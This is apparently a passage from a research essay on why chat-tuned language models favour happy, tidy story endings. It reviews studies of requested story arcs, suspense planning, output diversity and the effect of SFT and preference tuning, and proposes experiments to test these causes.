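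*Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (2024) found all four responses, although its prompts had nothing to do with endings. It asked models to write stories in which a given statement, such as a conspiracy theory, was true. GPT-3.5 refused to write about some of the harsher stereotypes, and it also wrote many stories that barely mentioned the statement or left it out. Mistral-7B-OpenOrca, a small open model, usually softened the request by making the statement false and having one character believe it. Zephyr, another small model, did treat the statements as true, but nearly all its stories followed the same outline, in which everyone thinks the statement is false until somebody proves it.

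Outright refusals are too rare to explain much of the shortage of unhappy endings. Russell and colleagues made 51,360 story requests for *StoryScope* and got 24 refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has 13 missing stories and Gemini 3 Flash has 11, while GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 wrote a story for every premise. Even if all 24 missing stories had ended unhappily, they would have raised the share of unhappy endings by less than 0.05 percentage points.

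Some of the premises were dark, including one about two burned bodies, but such short summaries may have left out the most disturbing material. Models could refuse more often when a user asks for graphic cruelty.

### Asking GPT-4 for a fall

Tian and colleagues ran a small experiment on GPT-4 that comes closest to a controlled test of unhappy endings. They specified the story arc, its number of major rises and falls, and the main character's situation at the start and end. They therefore told GPT-4 explicitly whether the story should end badly.

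| Story arc | Ends on a | Share of plots with no arc requested | Success rate when requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riches to Rags | Fall | 1.3% | 33% |
| Oedipus | Fall | 1.7% | 64% |
| Icarus | Fall | 2.9% | 67% |
| Cinderella | Rise | 17.2% | 33% |
| Double Man in a Hole | Rise | 12.6% | 54% |
| Rags to Riches | Rise | 13.0% | 57% |
| Man in a Hole | Rise | 51.3% | 71% |

The shares with no arc requested come from the main study, which used a different prompt, so only large differences between the last two columns are meaningful. The differences for the unhappy arcs are very large. GPT-4 wrote an Oedipus plot less than 2% of the time when no arc was requested, and nearly two-thirds of the time when asked for one.

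In Tian and colleagues' results, the average success rate is 55% for the three story arcs that end on a fall and 54% for the four that end on a rise. The paper concludes that models struggle with negative plots, but these figures do not support that as a general claim. Its example, Riches to Rags, shares last place with Cinderella, which ends in triumph.

GPT-4's share of unhappy endings may also be higher than these rates, because the test scored the whole arc. A story meant as Riches to Rags that opens with a short run of good luck is scored as an Icarus plot and counts as a miss, even though it ends just as badly. So if the three unhappy arcs were requested equally often, at least 55% of those requests produced an unhappy ending, compared with 6% of plots by default.

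The experiment does not show what GPT-4 wrote when it missed the requested arc. A story that missed Riches to Rags could be cheerful, a tragedy with a consoling last scene, or a tragedy with a different arc. The percentages also look like fractions of small numbers (33% and 67% are one third and two thirds), so the ranking of the arcs may depend heavily on chance. Since readers in the main study chose the same arc only about seven times in ten, some of the misses may be disagreements about the label.

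One story with a requested arc ends with a man named Tom in a burning manor. A woman in white guides him through the flames, and in his last moments he realises that she is leading him to his death. The published excerpt contains no consolation or lesson. An annotator who did not know how the researchers had prompted the model called it a neat twist, "especially unexpected" in an AI story. In another comment, an annotator complained about pairs of stories in which both endings were very positive. One story in each pair had a requested arc, and four of the seven arcs end happily, so some of those endings may have been what the prompt specified.

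A steady decline seems to be harder to get than a sudden fall. *All Stories Are One Story* (2025) describes a system that builds game levels around generated stories with a chosen emotional arc. When asked for a steady fall, the system produced stories whose mood stayed roughly flat or wavered around a mildly positive level. Stories meant to rise steadily didn't do so reliably either, so the problem may not have been specific to sadness. Most scores were above zero whatever the arc, and the study doesn't establish whether the stories were too cheerful or the emotion classifier scored them too positively.

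In *SENSE* (2026), a system for generating branching visual novels, requests for a rise or a fall did change the valence of the stories, but arousal stayed close to the language model's default. If that holds more widely, a user who asks for a sad story may get one that is sadder but no more intense.

### A test that would settle the question

None of these studies measures how often a current model complies when asked for a sad or unresolved ending. GPT-4's results with requested arcs are for a model from 2023 and don't measure closure.

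A proper test would start from perhaps 200 premises that describe an opening situation without hinting at the outcome. Base and chat-tuned versions of the same model would each write three stories per premise, one with no instruction about the ending, one with a request for a sad ending, and one with a request for an unresolved ending. Since a base model may ignore a request, the researchers would need to put it in a form that such a model naturally continues, such as a magazine's one-line description of "a tragic short story" above the opening. The chat-tuned version should also get that form, or the prompts will differ, as they did in the Olmo comparison.

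Readers who don't know each story's source or instruction would then judge separately whether the main character ends up badly off, whether the story consoles the reader or draws a lesson afterwards, and which questions it leaves open. With 200 stories in each group, the margin of error on a percentage would be at most 7 points either way. Human writers should get the same premises and instructions, since people asked for a sad ending may also add a comforting last paragraph.

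If the chat-tuned version complied about as often as the human writers, its happy endings would be only a default. If it softened its endings and the base version did not, chat training would be the likely cause. If both versions softened them, the explanation would have to include something earlier, such as the text that the base model learned from. The results could easily differ between requests for sad endings and requests for unresolved ones. A model might readily write a character's death but still settle every remaining question in the plot.

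### Planning for suspense

Researchers have studied requests for suspense more. In a second experiment, Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 outline each plot before writing it. In one version, they asked only for an outline. In another, they defined the point of no return, the major setback and the climax, and asked the model to mark them in its outline. In a third, they replaced the model's setback and climax with ones by human writers.

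Readers ranked the three resulting stories for suspense. The story from the plain outline came last 82% of the time and first 8% of the time. The one with GPT-4's own turning points came first 48% of the time, and the one with human turning points 46%. So GPT-4 could write a good enough setback once the prompt defined one. The human turning points did not add more suspense, partly because they sometimes made the rest of the plot illogical.

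The paper summarises these results as a 40% improvement in suspense and a 45% improvement in diversity. Both figures are differences in percentage points, which makes them easy to misread. The suspense figure is the difference between 48% and 8% of first places. The diversity figure comes from comparing sets of stories with and without requested arcs. Readers found the set with arcs more diverse 68% of the time and the other set 23% of the time. Every percentage in that comparison fits a total of just 22 judgements. The requested arcs led to more varied conflicts, with 55% of judgements in their favour and 5% against, but this result is about the kinds of conflict, not the amount.

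Xie and Riedl (2024), in *Creating Suspenseful Stories*, based their method on a psychological theory that readers feel suspense as a character's ways out disappear. They first had GPT-3.5 invent a main character, a goal and a disaster that will follow if the character fails. The model then proposed the character's most likely action, gave a reason why it fails, and proposed another action in light of that failure. After a few rounds, it expanded each attempt into a chapter.

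In one example, a spy named Max Sterling tries to stop a terrorist attack. He bugs a secret meeting, but a double agent warns the terrorists. He then approaches a defector, who is too frightened to help. Finally, he sets out to break the group's encrypted messages.

For comparison, GPT-3.5 also wrote stories from a prompt that gave the same background and asked for "a full suspenseful story". Readers found the planned story more suspenseful in 84.9% of comparisons and the directly prompted story more suspenseful in 11.8%. So when asked directly for suspense, GPT-3.5 did much worse than it could. With Llama 2 13B, a small open model, the figures were 73.9% and 15.7%.

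A much simpler variant also helped. It used a single prompt specifying that the character fails twice, each time for some reason, and succeeds on the third attempt. GPT-3.5 had to invent everything else. Readers preferred these stories for suspense in 72.3% of comparisons with stories from the plain request, which they preferred in 12.7%. The full method still beat this variant by 80.4% to 9.9%, though some of its advantage may come from the length of its stories.

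Max succeeds in the end because the method leaves out the reason for failure in the last round. This design adds suspense while keeping the happy ending. Including a reason for failure in the last round too would turn the method into an easy test of compliance, because the model would have to write Max's defeat and readers could see whether it rescued him instead.

The newest planning method borrows its structure from human fiction. Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, applied it to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, using 32 prompts from EQ-Bench, a popular creative-writing test. It has three steps:

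1. A Claude Sonnet model reads a randomly chosen *New Yorker* story, or recalls a classic from its title, and breaks it into seven scenes. For each scene it notes what happens, which narrative technique the author uses and what makes the scene memorable.
2. The writing model adapts the seven scenes to the new story idea. The plan sets out what each scene is for, what the reader learns, what stays hidden and how the stakes rise.
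3. The model writes the story from this plan, with an added instruction to sustain tension.

Sui and colleagues measure the effect with the no-rate, the share of 100 endings predicted from a given point in a story that fail to match the real one. A higher no-rate means that the ending is harder to guess from the text so far. These are the averages over the last fifth of the stories, where human fiction is furthest ahead:

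| Writer | Without the plan | With the plan | Share of the gap to *The New Yorker* closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.137 | 0.340 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.296 | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.329 | 0.443 | 41% |
| *The New Yorker* | 0.607 | – | – |

All three improvements are statistically significant, and the plan had no significant effect on EQ-Bench's own quality scores. The paper's claim that the method closes roughly half the gap is slightly overstated, even for Sonnet. GPT-5.2 without a plan does almost as well as Sonnet with one, so the choice of model matters about as much as planning.

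It is unclear which part of the method raises the no-rate. The benchmark stories used for comparison came from a single request with no system message, whereas the planned stories were written under a system message that included an instruction to sustain tension. Perhaps that instruction alone would have raised the no-rate. Sui and colleagues say they still have to test the parts separately. Some of the improvement also comes from human authors, whose scenes supply the basic structure of each plot. A high no-rate is also compatible with any mood, since an unexpected wedding is as hard to predict as a murder.

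### Asking for something different

Vaguer requests have worked less well. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) tested whether models could avoid repeating one another. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with human stories of 200 to 300 words, and gave the prompts to ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. A judge then read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative.

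In a small test, human judges who were given a story by one model found another model's story more similar to it than a human's story in 91% of judgements. When the given story was by a human, they still chose a model's story over another human's 73% of the time. The 73% figure comes from only 11 sets of stories, but larger automatic comparisons that included the same frontier models showed the same tendency. The models seem to write something close to the average human story, while individual human stories differ from that average in different ways.

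Thennal D K and Hatzel then showed each model all the earlier stories, including those by other models in its group, and asked it for a story as different from them as possible. Each model repeated itself somewhat less, but the models' stories still resembled one another far more than they resembled human ones.

Raising the temperature did not solve the problem either, in tests on three training stages of Olmo 3 7B. In comparisons that tested whether a model's stories resemble each other, the SFT version's stories won 99% of the time at a temperature of 0.2 and 77% at 1.0. The versions that also had preference tuning hardly changed. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that variety in a larger Olmo model fell sharply at the DPO stage. But even at the highest temperature, the SFT version's stories were rarely closer to human stories than to other models' stories.

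These two experiments relied on the least accurate of the study's three automatic judges, which agreed with human readers 77% of the time. They also measured similarity, not mood. Ten models could all write tragedies and still score as highly similar. A model that fails to produce a new plot may still be able to end a familiar one with the hero's death. Unlike a request for an Oedipus plot, "as different as possible" doesn't tell a model what to change.

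Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Landscape*, found that a specific brief changes what a model plans. They gave six models a list of 200 story constraints, covering events, style, characters and setting, and had them choose the 20 most useful for planning a story. Each model did this 160 times under each of three ordinary instructions. GPT-5's selections varied the least. Under the basic instruction, two of its selections typically had nine or ten constraints in common, compared with two expected by chance.

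The researchers also gave GPT-5 four contrasting roles. The pessimistic writer exposes futility and shows how good intentions backfire, and the optimistic one leaves readers uplifted. In both roles, any two of GPT-5's selections shared roughly ten constraints, but the constraints it favoured differed sharply between the two roles. A third role, a safety-oriented writer who provides "unambiguous closure", narrowed its choices further, with any two selections sharing about twelve constraints.

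GPT-5 followed the dark brief and was consistent about what a pessimistic story needs. However, no one wrote the stories, so this study would not detect a model that chose bleak constraints and then softened them on the last page.

### Do single prompts underestimate the models?

Most of the comparisons with human fiction give the model one request and keep whatever comes back. A defender of the models could object that this measures lazy prompting rather than what the models can write. *New Yorker* authors usually revise for months and have editors, while the benchmark stories in *Spoiler Alert* had no planning and no second draft.

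The planning experiments mostly support this as far as ability is concerned. GPT-3.5 wrote much more suspenseful stories when a single prompt mentioned two failures, and GPT-4 produced most of the Icarus and Oedipus plots that researchers requested. Sui and colleagues' own method makes all three of their models hold tension better. Their statement that language models "systematically cannot hold tension" would therefore be more accurate if it said that models do not hold tension unless someone plans for it.

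The objection is much weaker against claims about defaults, because many users will type a sentence or two and read the single story that comes back. The human writers in these comparisons also wrote unhappy endings without being told to. In the 2020s films, 29% of plots end on a fall.

Better prompting also hasn't closed the gap so far. The later parts of the planned stories by Sonnet, Opus and GPT-5.2 are all still easier to predict than those of *New Yorker* fiction, and the models still sounded alike when asked for maximum difference. A stronger method could do better, so these results are only a lower limit on what the models can do.

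A reader who writes their own prompt and asks for the sister to lose in court gets the sad ending but knows it before starting the story. A program could avoid this by choosing an arc at random and hiding it from the user. If it chose arcs in the proportions found in human films, GPT-4's success rates imply that at least 14% of the plots would end on a fall. That is more than double the model's default of 6%, though possibly still only half the share in the films.

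## What in training could cause the pattern

GPT-4 wrote most of the unhappy story arcs that researchers asked for, so its happy endings are a default. Something in its training probably set that default. At least five causes are possible, and they differ in when the habit should appear and which stories it should affect.

| Possible cause | When the habit should appear | What should happen to the stories |
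|---|---|---|
| Human writing already leans positive | In the base model | As many happy endings as in human fiction, but no more |
| The example answers are tidy | At SFT | More closed endings, and happier ones only if the examples are happy |
| Raters prefer pleasant stories | At preference tuning | Happier endings in every genre |
| Raters prefer familiar stories | At preference tuning | More of each genre's usual ending, even if it is sad |
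| Safety training discourages harm on the page | At any chat stage | Less cruelty and crime, but as many deaths from illness |

Human writing leans positive, which may explain why the models' default is happy instead of sad, but not why it is so strong. People use positive words more often than negative ones, a tendency psychologists call the Pollyanna principle, and 71% of the films in Tian and colleagues' comparison end on a rise. A model that imitated those films perfectly would end 71% of its stories that way, but GPT-4 did so in 94%. The base version of Olmo also wrote about as much conflict as human authors, or more.

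Safety training may help explain why chat models play villains badly, but it doesn't explain the rest of the pattern well. A lost court case or a death from old age is harmless in a story, so safety training should not discourage it. Gemini 3 Flash gave 88% of its *StoryScope* stories a bleak setting, so its safety training evidently doesn't prevent bleak settings.

### How a taste for the familiar could spread

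Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour typical text and that this alone can make a model repeat itself. They draw on psychological findings that people like what they have met before and find easily read text more convincing. They write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x),

where x is the prompt, y is an answer and r_true is the answer's real quality. The base model gives the answer a probability of π_ref(y | x), which serves as a measure of how typical it is. The number α is the strength of the raters' taste for typical text, and ε is noise.

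RLHF raises the average reward but also subtracts a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from the base model. The model that balances the two best is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

If several answers are equally good, the exponential factor is the same for all of them and only the power γ matters. Raising the probabilities to a power above 1, then rescaling them to add up to 100%, makes the likeliest answer even likelier. Suppose the base model has three equally good endings for the farm story:

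| Ending | Base model | γ = 2 | γ = 6.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The siblings make up | 50% | 65.8% | 96.6% |
| The sister loses in court | 30% | 23.7% | 3.2% |
| Nothing is settled | 20% | 10.5% | 0.2% |

The last column uses α = 0.57, one of Zhang and colleagues' two estimates, and β = 0.1, the value Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues chose for DPO in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (2025). With these values, almost every story ends in reconciliation, although that ending is no better than the others.

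These numbers illustrate the mechanism but probably overstate its strength. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 500-token story, α would have to be divided by 500, which lowers γ to about 1.01. Some effect would remain, because small differences per token add up. If one 500-token story's average log-probability per token is 0.2 higher than another's, training would still multiply the ratio of the first story's probability to the second's by about three.

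The estimate comes from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings of a general assistant's answers. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and found that the raters tended to call the more typical answer more helpful. When they measured typicality with a second base model, α was 0.65. But equally correct answers can differ in clarity, so the apparent preference for typical text may partly be a preference for clarity. HelpSteer is also not a collection of fiction, and readers may want more novelty from a story than from practical advice.

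Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no retraining, in which the user asks for five answers, each with a probability, instead of one. In creative writing, this raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, so much of the variety evidently survives chat training. However, the diversity scores compare the meaning of whole texts and don't specifically measure how the stories end.

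### Familiar or merely pleasant?

The film comparison is a rough test of the typicality theory, because raising probabilities to a power never changes their order. If GPT-4's base model would write arcs in about the same proportions as the films, the films' rarest arc should become rarer in GPT-4's plots, and two equally common arcs should stay about equal. But Rags to Riches, the rarest arc in the films, was three times as common in GPT-4's plots. GPT-4 also wrote Cinderella about 13 times as often as Riches to Rags, though the two were almost equally common in the films.

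A preference for pleasant stories fits these figures better, since Rags to Riches and Cinderella end happily and Riches to Rags does not. The weak point of this test is that it uses films as a stand-in for the training data of GPT-4's base model, which included far more than films. If that data contained a lot of children's stories, the base model might have favoured Rags to Riches from the start.

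Typicality could also favour happy endings if their phrasing is more stock, because the formula applies to whole texts, not to kinds of ending. If a base model writes one stock happy ending 20% of the time and eight different unhappy endings 10% of the time each, then γ = 6.7 raises the happy ending's share to 93%. Nobody seems to have measured whether happy endings are more alike than unhappy ones.

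Raters' preference for pleasant stories would not have to be strong to produce this pattern. RLHF usually assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is the reward. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1, going from 71% to 94% happy endings takes a reward difference of about 0.19. Raters would produce that difference if they picked the happier of two otherwise equal stories only 55% of the time. This calculation assumes that training reaches its exact optimum, which it rarely does. A bias this small would be easy to miss, because a study would need about 900 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting it.

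*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 forum post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, recounts an anecdote about a language model whose developers had trained it too hard towards positive sentiment. Its stories drifted to a wedding party however they began. The program that scored sentiment probably gave weddings higher scores than other happy events, which would make a wedding the highest-scoring continuation of any story. The post gives no counts, and the model was rewarded for sentiment rather than for people's judgements of quality. The case shows that a reward can pull every plot towards one kind of happy scene, but it does not show that this happened to GPT-4.

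### Can example answers do the same?

*Mysteries of mode collapse* is mostly about text-davinci-002, an instruction-following OpenAI model. When janus had it write about a lawyer hired to represent a chatbot, the narrator kept walking out just as the story was getting started. Restarting from a slightly later point led to nearly the same ending, and the chatbot's makers were usually disappointed or relieved. The endings were premature but not very happy.

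In the post, janus originally blamed RLHF, but added a correction after learning that OpenAI had not used it on text-davinci-002. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply, says OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. It reports that text-davinci-002 showed more narrowing than RLHF models did, and that some RLHF models' output was less predictable than a base model's.

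So example answers can narrow a model's writing without any reinforcement learning. But people had rated those examples, so their tastes could have entered through SFT. It is therefore risky to infer the cause of a change from the training stage at which it appears. Conflict fell during SFT in Olmo's continuations of *New Yorker* stories, for example, but raters' tastes may still be the cause.

Recent work disagrees about whether SFT inherently makes writing less varied. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* reports that variety falls because the example answers are less varied than the base model's original training text, and that the loss is worse in larger models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that SFT can leave a model's writing either less or more varied than the text it should match, depending on the model and the data. The two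 findings are compatible if the examples affect variety more than the method does. Sui likewise suggests giving a model several unobvious continuations of a story instead of a single "gold" one.

The same seems to be true of reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares several lines of Olmo 3 models. The reasoning line and the ordinary chat line go through the same three stages but lose variety at different ones. In creative writing, a version trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no reward for stories, kept nearly all of the base model's variety. It also won only about half of its quality comparisons, so its writing had improved little.

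Preference tuning may not reduce the variety of content. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* counts only answers that meet a set standard. By that measure, preference-tuned models produce more variety of meaning than base or SFT models because more of their answers meet the standard, though their wording and sentence structure vary less. The paper used tasks that a program could score without human help, and fiction is hard to score that way. Still, if most of a base model's wild endings make no sense, losing them matters little.

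### A lighthouse in half the stories

Researchers can also look for a habit in the training data. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) did this for names, places and jobs. They asked four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small reasoning version of Olmo) for a story 5,000 times each, with prompts as simple as "Write a story."

Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 core words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, seven jobs such as keeper and clockmaker, and "lighthouse". More than half had a lighthouse. Lighthouses were common across the models, but the most common name was Elias in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT's and Elara in Olmo's.

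Only Olmo's training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno searched there. These are uses per million words:

| Word | Fiction in the text-prediction data | Fiction in the chat-training data | Olmo's own stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| lighthouse | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

The names very probably come from chat training, because they are much more common there than in the earlier text. The lighthouse is harder to explain. It is only about twice as common in the chat-training stories as in the earlier fiction, but Olmo uses it 194 times as often as the chat-training stories do.

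The evidence that preference data is the source of the pattern is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Core words appear in 3.0% of the SFT stories, 8.0% of the DPO stories and 10.9% of the final-stage stories, but the SFT set is so large that it still contains about two-thirds of all the stories with core words.

For the DPO stage, Hamilton and Mimno counted words only in the preferred answers. If lighthouses are equally common in the rejected answers, training on the pairs would do little to make the model write about them. Counting words in the rejected answers too would show whether preference tuning favors lighthouses. Generating stories from the same bare prompts with the Olmo checkpoint from each training stage would show at which stage the lighthouses appear.

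The prompts may partly explain the pattern. Many users whose conversations are in the data asked for something specific, often fan fiction or adult material. A model given only "Write a story" has no such request to follow, and may imitate the few examples that answered an equally vague prompt. Hamilton and Mimno speculate instead that chat training makes a model favor the safest of its examples. Stories from a safety dataset do have the highest rate of core words, 22.8%, but there are only 101 of them.

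The names are also evidence against the simplest form of the typicality theory. Sarah is surely more common than Elara in English fiction, but Elara appears in 2,627 of the generated stories and Sarah in 685. If training only amplified what the base model already produced most often, Sarah should be ahead. A modified form of the theory could still be true, in which SFT first makes a few new choices common and preference tuning then amplifies those.

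None of this evidence covers endings yet. The 11 words don't indicate who wins or what remains unsettled, since a story about a lighthouse keeper can end with him drowning or making peace with his daughter. But stories with core words make up under 4% of the fiction in Olmo's chat training and still dominate what it writes, so happy endings could also dominate a model's fiction without being common in its training data.

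### What readers reward

If raters cause the pattern, readers should like the stories that result. In a 2026 study in *Judgment and Decision Making*, reported by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. The researchers told some readers the wrong author, which separates the effect of the label from that of the text. Readers often rated ChatGPT's stories higher, although they placed more value on human authorship.

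The comparison used many readers but only three stories on each side, so one dull human story could produce much of the difference. Adding readers would only give a more precise measure of how dull that story was. The stories also differed in many ways besides their endings.

*I, ChatGPT*, by Appel, Malecki and colleagues, compares the language of human and AI-generated stories and how people experience them. Comparing whole stories cannot isolate the effect of the ending, however many stories are included, because a reader may enjoy a story for its clear sentences despite disliking how it ends. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to give readers the same story with different endings, varying happiness and closure separately.

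The choice of judges also matters. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had three chat models and writers with advanced creative-writing degrees imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Twenty-eight readers with the same kind of degree and 516 other college-educated readers judged the excerpts without knowing which ones people had written.

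The expert readers strongly preferred the human excerpts, while the general readers found the AI ones better written. The paper describes the experts' preference as six- to eightfold, but those figures are odds ratios. For writing quality, they mean that experts chose the AI excerpt a little over a quarter of the time and general readers about 57% of the time. General readers hardly agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts).

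Most people who rate chatbot answers are probably more like the general readers than the trained writers. If so, preference tuning would reward prose that trained writers dislike. A slight preference shared by raters could shape a model even if they disagree about almost every pair. The excerpts cannot show whether readers share a preference for happy endings, because the prompts specified the content in detail.

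### Retraining as a test of cause

Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of one author at a time, at a median cost of $81 per author. After this training, the experts chose the AI excerpt for quality 58% of the time and the general readers 70% of the time. An AI detector that had flagged 97% of the earlier excerpts flagged only 3% of the new ones, partly because they contained fewer clichés.

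Many of the habits that experts disliked were not permanent, since a modest amount of further training on books removed them. This result applies only to style, because the study did not measure endings or conflict. Its 450-word excerpts also had prescribed content, which left little room to decide how anything turned out. The same method could test endings if the retrained models wrote complete stories from openings that don't hint at the outcome.

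Chung and colleagues changed the preference tuning. They used stories from a Reddit writing forum, where many people answer the same prompt and readers vote, and in each pair they treated the story with more votes as the preferred one. Ordinary DPO weights every pair equally, but their version multiplies each pair's loss by δ, which measures how far the preferred story is from all the other stories for that prompt. They scale δ to average 1 for each prompt and equal 0 for the most typical story. The model therefore learns most from unusual stories that readers liked.

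With this method, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories almost as varied as the human ones. A reward model trained on the Reddit votes rated the quality of Llama's stories close to that of GPT-4o's. It also scored GPT-4o and other chat models above the human authors, which fits the idea that crowds reward what chat models write. However, it was trained only on human stories, so it may score machine-written ones inaccurately.

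In one prompt, a speaker asks a lover why he is shaking now that he is king. All four of GPT-4o's stories are about self-doubt, and in three of them a partner offers comfort. The same Llama model after ordinary DPO wrote about a king who murders his wife because of a prophecy while their son watches. The stories from the weighted-DPO version included one about a family that secretly hunts sea spirits.

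The story with the murder is the most interesting of these, because the model that wrote it was preference-tuned with no reward for variety. A model can apparently go through DPO and still write a brutal plot if the pairs consist of human stories and readers of fiction cast the votes. Olmo's preference pairs, by contrast, often pair a large model's answer with a tiny model's. But this comparison uses a single prompt, and GPT-4o differs from the Llama model in many other ways.

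Five of the paper's authors compared sets of story summaries without knowing which model had written them. They judged the weighted model's set more varied than GPT-4o's every time. They thought the best story was in the weighted model's set 68% of the time and in GPT-4o's 24% of the time. Nobody recorded whether the stories ended happily or left anything unresolved.

One study, *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, finds that emotional arcs and types of opening become less varied after this kind of training, even when the method is meant to preserve diversity. Such methods usually measure diversity by counting words or comparing meanings, and a hundred stories can differ in both and still end with the same emotional rise. The paper tentatively attributes the loss of variety to the model picking up preferences hidden in the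 training signal and exaggerating them, which is consistent with the arithmetic about raters who only slightly prefer the happier story.

Researchers could test that diagnosis directly with Olmo's public data. They could label the endings of both stories in every preference pair, remove the pairs in which the preferred story ends more happily, and repeat the DPO stage from the same SFT version. As a control, they would repeat it with an equal number of pairs removed at random. If raters' taste for pleasant stories is the cause, the model trained without the happier preferred stories should write more endings like the mother's reply in court than the control model does.
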